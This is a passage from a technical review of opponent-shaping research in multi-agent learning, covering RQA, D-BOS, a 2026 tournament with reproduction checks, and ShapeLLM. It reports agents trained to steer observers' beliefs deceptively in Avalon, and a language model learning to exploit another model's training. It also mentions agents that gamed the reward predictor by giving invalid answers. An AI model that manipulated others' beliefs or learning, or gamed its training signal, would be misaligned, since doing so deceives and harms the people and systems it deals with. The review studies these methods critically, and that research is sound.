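The cooperative policy cooperates and the punishing policy defects. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the co-player's by 3, so $Q^C$ is higher for cooperation than for defection whenever $\alpha_C$ is above one third. The predicted 50% doesn't affect this comparison. Even if the agent were certain its co-player would defect, $Q^C$ would be 4 for cooperation and 2 for defection.

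The prediction thus contributes less in this game than the method's description suggests. The players also move at the same time, so the co-player cannot respond to the action the agent is considering. The network can still learn that the two moves are correlated, because both players remember the same history. Replacing the predictor with a fixed guess would show how much of the cooperation depends on the learned prediction.

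Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) had used the same exchange of places in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*. In their example, a robot shares a room with a cat and can harm it. The robot's training target mixes its own value with the value it would expect in the cat's position. Robots that gave the cat more weight harmed it less often, but took longer to learn to survive. Bussmann and colleagues say that such an agent can be seen as maximising an estimate of both parties' combined reward. Morri and colleagues similarly describe $Q^C$ as a crude approximation of the two players' total.

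RQA has a designed incentive to cooperate, in the sense that its cooperative policy maximises the agent's own expected reward plus an estimate of another agent's. As the paper states, RQA neither modifies the rewards themselves nor shares them.

### When to punish

A policy that always cooperates is easy to exploit. When Morri and colleagues paired the cooperative policy with an ordinary PPO learner in the IPD, it earned 0.7 a round and the learner 3.7. They therefore added a rule for switching to the punishing policy. The agent keeps a score $G$ of how far the co-player has fallen short:

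$$G_t=\max\{0,\;G_{t-1}+\delta_t\},\qquad \delta_t=\sum_{b}\pi^C(b\mid s_t)\,Q^C(s_t,a_t,b)-Q^C(s_t,a_t,b_t)$$

Here $b_t$ is the co-player's actual move, and $\pi^C$ is the agent's own cooperative policy, used as the standard for how a cooperative co-player would have acted. When $G$ passes a threshold, the agent follows its punishing policy for $K$ steps, then resets $G$ to zero and returns to cooperation.

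With the one-round values above and a cooperative policy that never defects, each defection against a cooperating agent adds 3 to $G$. If the threshold is 5, a single defection goes unpunished and the second triggers the punishment. Compared with mutual cooperation, the co-player gains 1 from each defection and loses 2 in each round of punishment, so two rounds are enough to make the defections unprofitable. Cooperating between defections doesn't lower $G$ in this example, because the agent already expects the co-player to cooperate.

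The researchers also designed the switching rule, a delayed version of tit-for-tat, and set its threshold and the length of the punishment. The agent learns how to cooperate and punish in a particular game, but not when to do each.

### From self-play to teaching an ordinary learner

Morri and colleagues built RQA into a standard multi-agent actor-critic algorithm and tested it in four games. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. If the numbers match, both receive that number. The pair does best when both name 10, but each player does better by naming one less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. In the Stag Hunt, hunting together gives each player 4 and is already an equilibrium, but a player who hunts alone gets −1.

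When cooperative RQA agents played copies of themselves, they reached and maintained the highest total reward in the IPD and in both of these games, in all five runs. This is not very surprising, since both agents were maximising an estimate of their total reward. The comparison with QMIX is more informative, because QMIX trains on the actual sum of both rewards and still fell short in all three games. RQA also succeeded when the players' payoffs differed in size, although each game kept its basic structure for both players.

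The harder test was to play against a PPO learner trained to maximize only its own reward. In one version, the researchers trained the cooperative and punishing policies in self-play, froze them, and let only the PPO agent learn. In the other, both sides learned from the start. The table gives the two players' combined reward per round.

| Pairing | IPD | Stag Hunt | Traveler's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
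| Two PPO agents | 2.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| PPO with always-cooperative RQA | 4.4 | 6.7 | 13.4 |
| PPO with frozen, switching RQA | 5.99 | 8.00 | 19.3 |
| PPO with learning, switching RQA | 5.99 | 7.98 | 16.8 |
| Best possible | 6 | 8 | 20 |

The learner came to cooperate almost perfectly when trained against the frozen agent. Any fixed policy that reciprocates strongly enough should produce the same result in the IPD, so a hand-written tit-for-tat player would have been a useful baseline. The result when both agents learn is more impressive, because the PPO agent could have settled into defection before the RQA agent had learned to punish it.

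In CleanUp-lite, apples grow only if someone does the unrewarded work of cleaning a river, and no single action counts as defection. RQA agents again earned the highest total in self-play and shared it evenly, whereas QMIX earned a high total but divided it unequally. Against PPO, the switching agent learned to zap its co-player as a punishment. It tried to do so about 60,000 times during training, compared with 11,000 in self-play. Its PPO partner cleaned somewhat more, but the pair's total reward was 16, compared with 18 when PPO was paired with the always-cooperative agent and 14 for two PPO agents. These differences are within the variation between runs. A zapped player is frozen and can't clean, and Morri and colleagues suggest that punishment also helps less where the main difficulty is coordination.

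### Why the other seat has to look similar

The exchange of places assumes that the co-player has roughly the same preferences as the agent. Morri and colleagues require both players to have the same actions and the same "game logic", meaning the same ranking of outcomes. This rules out a buyer and a seller, as well as the two players in the negotiation game used to test Advantage Alignment. In that game, the players value items differently and each item should go to the player who values it more, so the exchange would work only if the Q-function also exchanged their valuations.

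Even when the players have identical roles, the published formula swaps only their actions, not the state $s$. If the agent is in the river and its co-player is in the orchard, the second term gives the value of the agent making the co-player's move from the river. Bussmann and colleagues instead built a new state in which the robot and the cat had swapped positions, which required special code for each game.

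RQA also assumes that each player sees the full state and both actions. Its policy update formula averages over the co-player's actual policy, which the agent is not supposed to know. Anyone using the method with an unfamiliar co-player would have to replace that policy with an estimate.

Morri and colleagues limit RQA to two players so that it is clear who defected and whom to punish. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) uses learned models in a larger group, where players meet at random, decide how much to donate, and rate each other's behaviour. The learner fits a model of each co-player's policy from public observations. It then differentiates through these models to find how a donation will affect its reputation and, later, the donations it receives. The learner reached 99% of the reward that full cooperation would give, with no added reward or shaping term.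 But the other players were fixed and already followed norms that reward players in good standing, so they provided the incentive to cooperate, much as tit-for-tat players in a training pool would.

### Shaping what observers believe

Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping (D-BOS) steers what other players believe about the agent. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, study games in which each agent has a hidden role $z$, such as spy or loyal team member. The agent assumes that an observer updates its belief $b_t(z)$ by Bayes' rule after each action:

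$$b_{t+1}(z)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,z)\,b_t(z)}{\sum_{z'}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,z')\,b_t(z')}$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observes. Suppose an observer thinks a player is equally likely to be a spy or loyal, and sees an action that spies take 80% of the time and loyal players 20%. Its suspicion rises from 50% to 80%. If spies took the action only 50% of the time, it would rise to 71%.

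D-BOS applies this update $k$ times and uses a learned critic to estimate the agent's future reward given the resulting beliefs. Because every step is differentiable, the agent can calculate how to change its policy to give observers beliefs that benefit it. Sane and colleagues add the resulting gradient to ordinary PPO. The calculation leaves out the observers' weights and learning rules, and the beliefs it tracks change within a single game.

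The experiments compared D-BOS with plain PPO and with Bayesian Belief Manipulation (BBM), an earlier method that rewards agents for hiding their roles. In Avalon, two spies try to sabotage the missions of three loyal players. In Rescue-the-General, one agent hunts a general whom four others try to save. The multi-agent Coin Game has three observers and one player with a secret role, either selfish or altruistic. The first two columns show how often the deceiving side won, and the last shows the shaping agent's return.

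| Method | Avalon | Rescue-the-General | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34.3% | 10.1% | −4.96 |
| BBM | 24.3% | 4.7% | −5.31 |
| D-BOS, $k=1$ | 36.3% | 18.5% | −5.00 |
| D-BOS, $k=3$ | 42.3% | 20.5% | −5.01 |
| D-BOS, $k=5$ | 41.3% | 6.6% | −4.23 |
| D-BOS, $k=1$, separate model of each observer's view | 55.7% | – | – |

Sane and colleagues conclude that the method can help in controlled mixed-motive games and is more sensitive in richer ones. Their scores support only the second claim. The clearest gain came in Avalon, one of the richer games, where a spy needs to deceive the loyal players without confusing its partner. Once the agent modelled what each observer could see, all three of its runs beat all three PPO runs. In the small, controlled Coin Game, two of the three settings did no better than PPO, and the third's lead over PPO was smaller than its standard error of 0.85.

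The method can be fragile in Rescue-the-General, where looking five steps ahead did worse than not shaping at all, and even the result for three steps has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Sane and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in the gradient when the agent misjudges what observers see. The limit grows with the square of $k$, the number of steps the agent looks ahead, and also grows as beliefs approach certainty. If the probability of the least likely role falls from 10% to 1%, the limit becomes 100 times as large. The collapse at $k=5$ is consistent with this, but an upper limit doesn't establish the cause, and looking five steps ahead did no comparable harm in the other games.

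The researchers left out LOLA, M-FOS and Advantage Alignment because, they said, these methods need too much compute to run in these environments. For Advantage Alignment this is questionable, since a single GPU had been enough to train it on the seven-player commons game. They also tested D-BOS only against opponents that had trained alongside it.

D-BOS has less cooperation built into its objective than the other methods here, because its critic learns only from the game's own rewards. The same gradient will make an agent honest or deceptive, depending on which earns more reward. The experiments give little evidence that D-BOS leads self-interested agents to cooperate. The spies in Avalon work together because the game rewards them as a team. The Coin Game is the only social dilemma among the three environments, and Sane and colleagues measured success there by the shaping agent's return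 alone.

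## The 2026 tournament and the attempts to reproduce earlier methods

Most results on opponent shaping come from researchers testing their own method, who also chose the version of the game and the methods to compare it with. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues entered nine learning methods in a single tournament, after checking whether they could reproduce the published results of the earlier ones. One of the nine was their own, so they too had a stake in the outcome.

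### DUOS: a learned update rule

Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping (DUOS) uses a recurrent neural network to learn the agent's update rule, instead of a rule written by researchers, such as the policy gradient. The agent plays a memory-one policy, which the network revises after each 20-round match. For the opening round and each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, the network receives how often the situation arose, how often the co-player then cooperated, the agent's own probability of cooperating and the agent's average reward. It also receives the agent's own payoffs, but has no access to the co-player's policy, rewards or learning rule.

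For each situation, the network outputs a number $y$ between −1 and 1, which shifts the agent's probability of cooperating from $p$ to $p'$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+y$$

The largest possible change raises a probability of 50% to 73%, and a second change of that size raises it to 88%, so the agent needs several matches to reverse its behaviour. The network processes each match twice, once with the names of the two actions swapped, and averages the results, so the rule cannot favour cooperation just because of its label.

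A lifetime is a series of matches that begins with a random policy. Training adjusts the recurrent network to maximise the agent's reward over lifetimes of 100 matches, with extra weight on the early matches. The co-player also learns during the lifetime, so an agent that steers that learning well earns more reward in later matches. Lee and colleagues add random noise to the network's outputs, play four lifetimes from the same starting policies, and reinforce the changes that led to more reward than in the other three lifetimes. This method doesn't require differentiating through any player's learning.

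In the first stage of training, the agent plays against copies of itself, naive learners, and near-constant cooperators and defectors. The second stage adds exploiters, networks trained to earn as much as possible against the current rule. An exploiter is given the agent's policy for the next match before choosing its own. In this stage, 30% of the training lifetimes are against copies, 30% against exploiters, 25% against naive learners and 15% against a wider set of fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat. The exploiters made little difference in the IPD, where the tournament score was 2.16 without them and 2.18 with them. They helped more in Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game.

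### Shared credit in self-play

When the agent trains against a copy of itself, both receive credit for the average of their two values:

$$V^{\text{credited}}=\tfrac12\,(V^1+V^2)$$

The tournament used IPD payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one player defects on a cooperator. Sharing the credit removes the dilemma:

| Moves | Agent's own payoff | Payoff credited in self-play |
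|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Agent cooperates, copy defects | 0 | 2.5 |
| Agent defects, copy cooperates | 5 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |

Whatever the copy does, the agent increases its own payoff by defecting but increases the credited payoff by cooperating.

Lee and colleagues justify this by symmetry. Both copies use the same rule, so each can expect the average reward, and training selects the rule that earns an agent the most when its co-player also uses it. This is a sensible aim for a designer who expects many copies to meet. A self-interested player, however, would change its rule if it could gain by doing so while its co-player kept the old one. Cooperation between copies of DUOS therefore shows that agents can learn to coordinate from random starting policies without seeing each other's policies, but not that self-interested training would lead them to cooperate.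 The researchers could test this by repeating the training with each copy credited only for its own reward.

M-FOS provides better evidence on that point. Under its original self-play schedule, which starts with naive learners, two M-FOS agents each trained on their own reward and averaged 2.99 a round with each other. However, they could see each other's policies, which DUOS agents cannot do.

### How the tournament worked

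The five games were the IPD, Matching Pennies, Chicken, Stag Hunt and the Coin Game. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In every game except the Coin Game, each pair of agents played 128 lifetimes of 50 matches, with 20 rounds in each match. A method's score was its average reward per round against all the other methods. To combine scores across games, the researchers rescaled them so that the best method in each game got 1 and the worst got 0.

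The entrants had very different amounts of information. This is what each could use during play in the four games with payoff tables:

| Method | Information about the game and the co-player |
|---|---|
| DUOS | Its own payoffs and both players' moves in the last match |
| Shaper, COALA-PG | Its own history of play |
| M-FOS, history version | Both players' moves in the last match |
| M-FOS, standard version | The co-player's policy |
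| Naive learner | The co-player's policy, from which it computed an exact gradient |
| LOLA, POLA | The co-player's moves and payoffs, and an assumption that it is a naive learner |
| Reciprocator | The co-player's policy and payoffs, and 2,048 practice matches before each update |

DUOS had less information than most of its competitors, but its training suited the tournament better. It trained with matches of the same length as the tournament's and with many kinds of co-player, while M-FOS, Shaper and COALA-PG trained only against naive learners.

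COALA-PG was at a particular disadvantage. It had learned to shape neural networks that took small steps after batches of 16 parallel games, but in the tournament it played one game at a time against a naive learner that took large, exact gradient steps. In the IPD, it earned 2.02 a round to the learner's 1.93, so it was not shaping the learner effectively. COALA-PG finished last, but this is weak evidence of how well it works under the conditions it was designed for.

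### Results

Only four of the nine methods played all five games, so the overall ranking covers just these four:

| Method | IPD | Matching Pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.727 | 0.680 | 0.815 |
| Shaper | 0.631 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.902 | 1.000 | 0.713 |
| M-FOS | 0.583 | 0.646 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.844 | 0.614 |
| Naive learner | 0.150 | 0.000 | 0.868 | 0.637 | 0.302 | 0.391 |

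DUOS came first overall but won only the IPD. In Chicken and Stag Hunt, it used the rule it had learned in the IPD, without further training.

The rescaled scores depend heavily on which other methods take part. In Chicken, the naive learner scored 0.868 when Shaper was included and 0.196 when it wasn't, although its actual reward was slightly lower with Shaper, 1.53 a round compared with 1.64. DUOS had the highest average of these methods with or without Shaper.

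DUOS came first in the IPD with an average of 2.18 a round, followed by LOLA with 1.96. It did so despite earning less than its co-player in six of its eight pairings, because the score counts an agent's own reward and not how much it beat its co-player by. In Stag Hunt, DUOS earned more than every co-player but came fifth of seven.

DUOS earned nearly a quarter of its IPD total against the naive learner, averaging 3.96 a round. By the last match, the learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. Over the whole lifetime, the learner averaged 0.90, less than it would have earned by always defecting. If the naive learner were excluded, DUOS would still be ahead of LOLA, but only by 1.93 to 1.83.

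To check that this was shaping, Lee and colleagues replayed the lifetimes with DUOS playing its final policy from the first match. The learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds at the end, and DUOS earned 1.42 a round over the lifetime. DUOS had therefore made the learner cooperate by changing its policy from match to match, and no single policy would explain the result. The effect also carried over to a faster learner, since the tournament's naive learner took steps at least 2.5 times as large as those of any learner DUOS had met in training.

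Copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds over the lifetime and 99.8% by the end. Agents from different training runs did about as well together, so they had not simply learned to recognise a partner from the same run. However, they had all trained with shared credit.

Different methods seldom cooperated with each other. Both players averaged more than 2 a round in only three of the 36 IPD pairings, and LOLA played in all three. It earned 2.90 to the naive learner's 2.60, 2.76 to DUOS's 2.58, and 2.72 to the Reciprocator's 2.47. M-FOS and Shaper stayed close to mutual defection with each other. The averages include the early matches, when many agents still had random policies, but 50 matches were enough for DUOS to cooperate with its copies.

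Agents that had learned to exploit also lost reward in Chicken. M-FOS and Shaper kept driving straight, DUOS did not yield, and most of their rounds ended in a crash. In a version of the tournament without Shaper, Lee and colleagues replaced DUOS's IPD rule with one trained on Chicken. DUOS then yielded more often and its reward rose from 1.81 to 2.11 a round, but it dropped from first to third because its co-players gained even more.

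DUOS did not learn to shape its opponents in the Coin Game. The game has too many situations for DUOS to adjust its policy in each one separately, so its network could only multiply an ordinary policy-gradient step by a number between −1 and 1. It used a separate multiplier for each of nine combinations of the players' latest pickups. After training, all nine were between 0.99 and 1.00, which made the agent a plain policy-gradient learner. It earned 0.048 a step and came third of five, well behind Shaper, which earned 0.334. Lee and colleagues think this form of rule is too restrictive. Their evidence for a learned rule that shapes others therefore comes from games small enough to describe with five probabilities.

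### The reproduction checks

The researchers wrote down the pass mark for each check before running it, except for one later test of COALA-PG. The table gives the main results.

| Method and published result | Outcome of the check |
|---|---|
| LOLA with exact gradients, scores in the IPD | Matched |
| POLA with exact values, agreement with the original code | Matched |
| M-FOS, scores against a naive learner in the IPD | Passed on both seeds |
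| Shaper, reward against a naive learner in the IPD | 2.97 against a pass mark of 3.15, with one of three seeds passing |
| Reciprocator, shaping in the IPD | 0 of 8 seeds with the paper's formula, 8 of 8 with the released code |
| COALA-PG, extortion of naive learners | Passed |
| COALA-PG, cooperation in the mixed pool | 0.035 against a pass mark of 0.5 |
| LOQA, tit-for-tat-like policy in the IPD | 1 of 3 seeds with the paper's settings, 0 of 3 with the released code's |
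| Advantage Alignment, tit-for-tat-like policy in the IPD | 0 of 6 seeds |

In the Coin Game, M-FOS did better against naive learners than its paper reports, but its self-play schedule passed on only one of three seeds. The check of the Reciprocator in the same game was inconclusive because a pair of naive learners also exceeded the pass mark in one of the two control runs.

Published settings were often unreliable. In Matching Pennies, M-FOS reached 0.134 with the learning rate printed in its paper and 0.194 with the one in the original code, while the paper reports 0.20. Shaper's paper and code give different network sizes and learning rates. The Reciprocator passed only with the code that Zhou and colleagues released. A failure to reproduce a method from its paper's description alone could therefore be due to an error in the description.

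#### Advantage Alignment

This problem is most serious for Advantage Alignment, which adds the product of the two players' advantages to an ordinary policy gradient. Lee and colleagues could not adapt the public code of Duque and colleagues to the IPD, so they rebuilt the method on LOQA's code. All six failures in the table come from this rebuilt version. LOQA itself passed in only one of six runs on the same code, so a shared fault could explain both results.

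The researchers also had to guess some of the settings. Duque and colleagues do not give their IPD payoffs. Their text describes an agent that remembers the whole game, but the caption of the figure showing the result refers to a one-step history. Lee and colleagues ran three seeds with the usual payoffs of −1, −3, 0 and −2, and three with 1.5 added to each payoff.

Adding a constant to the payoffs can affect training because the critic's predictions usually start near zero. With the usual payoffs, random play averages −1.5 a round, so early results are worse than predicted and the estimated advantages are negative. Adding 1.5 brings the average to zero. The later study of climate investment suggested that Advantage Alignment learns to cooperate partly because early advantages are positive, which neither set of payoffs would produce. Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 would be a useful further test.

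If the method worked in half of all runs, six failures in a row would happen less than 2% of the time. The six failures are therefore strong evidence that this reconstruction does not work, but weak evidence about the original experiment.

#### LOQA

The LOQA result is more troubling, because Aghajohari and colleagues released their IPD code and the command to run it. A reproduction could still go wrong, though, because the published details are inconsistent. The paper gives the length of training as 4,500 iterations in one place and 7,000 in another, and longer training can make LOQA's policy worse. The paper's settings also have the agent account for its effect on only the next two rounds of rewards, but according to the code's documentation, the main results used the whole remaining game.

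The published policy is an average over ten seeds, which could hide runs that failed. Three seeds are too few to measure how often runs fail. If LOQA succeeded in 70% of runs, at most one success in three runs would still happen about 22% of the time. Over all six runs, a result this poor would happen only about 1% of the time. A 70% success rate therefore seems unlikely under the settings Lee and colleagues used, although a lower one is possible.

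#### COALA-PG

Lee and colleagues rebuilt COALA-PG from the paper by Meulemans and colleagues, and their version learned to extort naive learners faster than the original had. This suggests that the central part of their version was correct, which makes its failure in the mixed pool more informative than the failures of Advantage Alignment. It still did not cooperate when they reran it with the original paper's eight optimisation steps per iteration instead of one.

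The proposed route from extortion to cooperation therefore has no independent support in agents that learn from sampled games. The exact-gradient analysis behind it does not depend on this experiment. But cooperation in the mixed pool requires agents to distinguish naive learners from learning-aware ones and treat them differently, and a small difference in training could prevent that. Without the original code, it is hard to know whether the method is fragile or the reconstruction contains a mistake.

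#### How fair were the checks?

The researchers set the pass marks in advance and published every failure, which makes it harder to accuse them of choosing results that favoured DUOS. They still had to decide which methods to admit. Shaper and LOQA each passed on one of three seeds, but only Shaper was admitted, with a warning attached. Shaper's average was close to its pass mark, which may justify the difference. As a result, the tournament included neither LOQA nor Advantage Alignment, so DUOS's first place is not evidence of how it compares with them.

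The failed attempts to reproduce LOQA and Advantage Alignment covered only the IPD. Lee and colleagues did not try to reproduce either method's results in the Coin Game, or Advantage Alignment's results in the negotiation and commons games. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* also applies Advantage Alignment, to language models, but it is not an independent check because some of the researchers behind *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* worked on it. The original authors have had little time to respond to the November paper. They could settle much of the question by releasing the missing code and reporting the results for each seed separately.

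### Ten agents and a reputation system

*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares shaping methods with a different approach in a group of ten agents. The agents play a donation game in which each can give up 0.3 in reward to give its partner 0.5, so mutual cooperation earns each player 0.2. They meet in random pairs for 50 steps, so any two agents meet only five or six times in an episode. They also rate one another from −1 to 1 and share their ratings with their neighbours in a social network.

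Song and colleagues propose COOPER, a method in which each agent learns from the game's rewards how to combine its neighbours' ratings, revise its own rating after a meeting and act on it. In a network of ten agents, a few of them highly connected, COOPER agents cooperated 72.6% of the time. The researchers report that COOPER did significantly better than LOLA and Advantage Alignment, and suggest that these two shaping methods made poor use of the reputation information.

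The comparison is difficult to evaluate. Song and colleagues plot the results but give no scores for the two shaping methods. They also do not explain how they extended LOLA from one co-player to nine, or what weight they gave the shaping term in Advantage Alignment. COOPER has network modules designed for reputation, which the other two methods lack. Giving Advantage Alignment the same modules would show whether its learning rule or its network caused its weaker result.

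Random pairing also causes a problem for Advantage Alignment, because its shaping term does not record which co-player was responsible for past results. An agent that has just met a defector would therefore learn to punish its next partner, even if that partner has always cooperated. Because any two agents meet so rarely, this mistake could easily outweigh the benefits of reciprocity. Reputation helps because it links past behaviour to a particular player.

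COOPER's own cooperation rate also varied with the conditions. With the same number of training steps, it fell to 39.8% with 30 agents and 33.6% with 60. When ten agents could misreport their ratings, it fell to 47%. It was 38% when all of them began with the best possible rating instead of a neutral one.

In a fully connected network, the agents learned an unusual norm. After cooperating with a partner, an agent lowers its rating of that partner and defects at their next meeting. It then raises the rating and cooperates again. Two such agents cooperate every other time and average 0.1 per meeting. Song and colleagues call this a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that defects once out of turn gains 0.3 immediately but loses it at the next meeting. But in their simplified version of the rule, an agent's next move depends only on its own previous move. A partner that always defected would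 receive 0.5 at every other meeting and average 0.25, more than twice what it would earn by following the norm.

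## ShapeLLM: one language model shaping another's training

Most of the learning agents in the experiments so far were small networks trained from scratch on a single game. A large language model starts with billions of weights and extensive training on text. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) tested whether one language model could steer what another learned during training. Its method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS and Shaper. The shaper exploited its co-player almost completely in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The two cooperated only in games where the shaper earned most by cooperating.

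### Why earlier methods did not fit

LOLA's second derivatives, already noisy for small policies, become very expensive for a language model.

M-FOS avoids the derivatives. However, for games larger than the IPD, Lu and colleagues had the meta-policy guide a second network, so copying that design directly would require one large model to steer another.

Shaper keeps its memory in the hidden state of a recurrent network. A transformer has no such state, so any information it uses about earlier episodes has to be in its input. If the input held a full record, it would grow with every round.

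### How ShapeLLM works

Both players start from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with about two billion weights. Segura and colleagues fine-tuned it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Training updates only $A$ and $B$. The rank $r$, which sets how thin they are, was 2, and the scaling factor $\alpha$ was 32. With the frozen weights compressed to 4 bits each, a run fit on one A100 processor with 40 GB of memory.

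In each round, both models receive a short prompt that lists the two actions and their payoffs, and they reply with a single letter, such as C or D. After the first round, the prompt also includes both players' actions from the previous round. The naive learner gets nothing more, so it sees only five different prompts in a game and plays a memory-one policy. The shaper's prompt also includes counts of how often each of the four outcomes has occurred so far. These counts carry over between episodes, and the prompt stays about the same length however many rounds they cover.

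The counts show how often the co-player has cooperated and, when added up, how many rounds have passed. They do not record the order of events. If the shaper always defects, a co-player that cooperates for ten rounds and then defects for ten leaves the same counts as one that does the reverse.

Training consists of a series of trials, each with four steps:

1. The players play five games in parallel, each 20 rounds long. This is one episode.
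2. The naive learner updates its weights with PPO, using those 100 rounds, to increase its reward per episode.
3. The players repeat the first two steps until they have played five episodes. The shaper's weights stay fixed, but its counts keep growing.
4. The shaper updates its weights with PPO to increase its total reward over all five episodes, and its counts return to zero.

If $r^1_{e,t}$ and $r^2_{e,t}$ are the shaper's and the learner's rewards in round $t$ of episode $e$, the two objectives for each parallel game are

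$$\text{shaper: }\sum_{e=1}^{5}\sum_{t=1}^{20}r^1_{e,t}\qquad\qquad\text{naive learner: }\sum_{t=1}^{20}r^2_{e,t}$$

As in M-FOS, the shaper can therefore gain by giving up reward in one episode if the learner's next updates increase its reward in later episodes. ShapeLLM also relies on the fixed division between fast and slow learners that Weis and colleagues criticised.

Training lasted 200 to 300 trials, and the learner made five updates in each, for a total of 1,000 to 1,500. M-FOS and Shaper train against a new co-player in every trial. In ShapeLLM, however, the learner appears to have kept its weights from one trial to the next, because five small updates could hardly have produced the changes in behaviour that the study reports.

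The long objective made training unstable. PPO also trains the model to predict its future reward, which for the shaper ranges from the total for a whole trial down to the reward for a single round. The initial prediction errors were so large that they outweighed the training signal for choosing actions. Some agents learned to answer with letters that were not valid moves, because this made their rewards easier to predict. Segura and colleagues dealt with this by giving the prediction error much less weight.

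### Results in five games

The IPD payoffs are the same as in the RQA experiments. Players get 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In Matching Pennies, the shaper wins 1 point if the two choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In Chicken, two players who swerve get 2 each and two who drive straight lose 5 each. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. In Stag Hunt, two players who hunt stag get 4 each and two who hunt hare get 1 each. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0. The cooperative prisoner's dilemma differs from the IPD only in giving the shaper 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation.

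The table shows average rewards per round after training. The last column, calculated from the payoffs, gives the most that a fixed strategy could earn in the long run against a co-player that had learned the best reply to it.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its co-player | Limit for a fixed strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 3.67 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
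| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 4 |
| Cooperative prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 | 6 |

The shaper's results come from five random seeds in each game. The baselines used five seeds for the IPD and Matching Pennies and ten for the other games.

The shaper scored higher than any fixed strategy could only in the IPD and Matching Pennies. In Chicken, an agent that always drove straight would do just as well, since the learner's best reply is to swerve. The shaper learned a similar strategy, and early in training it began to swerve much less often. When two naive learners played each other, one also ended up swerving while the other drove straight, but which one swerved varied from run to run.

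### From cooperation to exploitation in the IPD

In this version of the IPD, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. The final scores therefore imply that the shaper cooperated in about 3% of rounds and the learner in more than 99%. The learner would have earned at least 1 point a round by always defecting, ten times what it got.

No fixed strategy could hold a learner there if the learner kept finding its best reply. To make constant cooperation worth as much as constant defection, a player has to cooperate in at least a third of rounds, which limits its own average to 4 − 1/3, or 3.67. The shaper got past this limit by changing its behaviour as the learner changed. According to Segura and colleagues, it went through three phases during training:

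- It started out cooperating often, then sharply reduced its cooperation.
- It held its cooperation at a steady level, which kept the learner cooperating.
- It slowly cut back further until it was defecting nearly all the time.

The payoffs may explain why the middle phase works. Suppose the shaper cooperates 40% of the time after the learner cooperates and never after it defects. Each time the learner cooperates, it gives up 1 and gets back 1.2 on average, so its updates favour cooperation.

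By the last phase, the learner had almost stopped defecting. At its final rate of cooperation, it defected about once in 400 rounds, or once every four updates. PPO learns from the actions a model takes, so the learner had very little experience showing that defecting would now earn more reward. This is probably why it kept cooperating for almost no reward.

One of the study's checks supports this explanation. When Segura and colleagues reversed the order of the two actions in the prompt, both models started by cooperating in about 99% of rounds, and in some runs their behaviour never changed. They had to add a bonus for unpredictable choices and phased it out during training. A learner that always kept some of that bonus would still try defection occasionally and might be much harder to exploit.

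The result in Matching Pennies raises the same issue. Khan and colleagues had argued, using rock-paper-scissors, that a shaper unable to adapt within a trial would have to play at random, because its co-player would learn to beat anything else. The language-model shaper won about 99.5% of rounds, and its wins were split equally between heads and tails. Its co-player could have won nearly every round by making the opposite choice each time, but did not learn to do so.

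Segura and colleagues also cut the learner's learning rate in Matching Pennies to a tenth of the usual value, because two naive learners had otherwise settled on predictable choices instead of random ones. The shaper's learning rate was more than twice the learner's in this game, but only a tenth of it in the IPD. Some of the shaper's advantage in Matching Pennies may therefore come from facing a slow learner.

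### Joint gains

In Stag Hunt, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hare, which earned them 1 each. With a shaper, every run ended with both players hunting stag. Both players benefited, but the shaper did not have to give up anything in the long run, because hunting stag together is the best outcome for each player. An agent that always hunted stag would give the learner a reason to join it.

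All the runs of the cooperative prisoner's dilemma ended in mutual cooperation. In this version, the researchers had raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, above the 4 it gets for exploiting a cooperator. They suggest that the extra payoff could represent an intrinsic reward for reaching the best collective result. The learner's payoffs were the usual ones, so it still gained 1 by defecting in any single round, and the shaper had to teach it to cooperate.

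The experiment shows that a language model can teach its co-player to cooperate when it has an incentive to do so. Because the higher payoff removed the shaper's incentive to defect, the result does not show that cooperation can arise between self-interested players in a social dilemma. With the ordinary payoffs, the same method led to a combined reward of 4.06 a round, about twice what two naive learners earned, but left the co-player worse off than under mutual defection.

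Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. The shaper then does better by cooperating in each round, whatever its co-player does, and the one-round equilibrium is for the shaper to cooperate while its co-player defects. A purely altruistic reward can therefore leave an agent open to exploitation.

### Checks on memory, prompts and co-players

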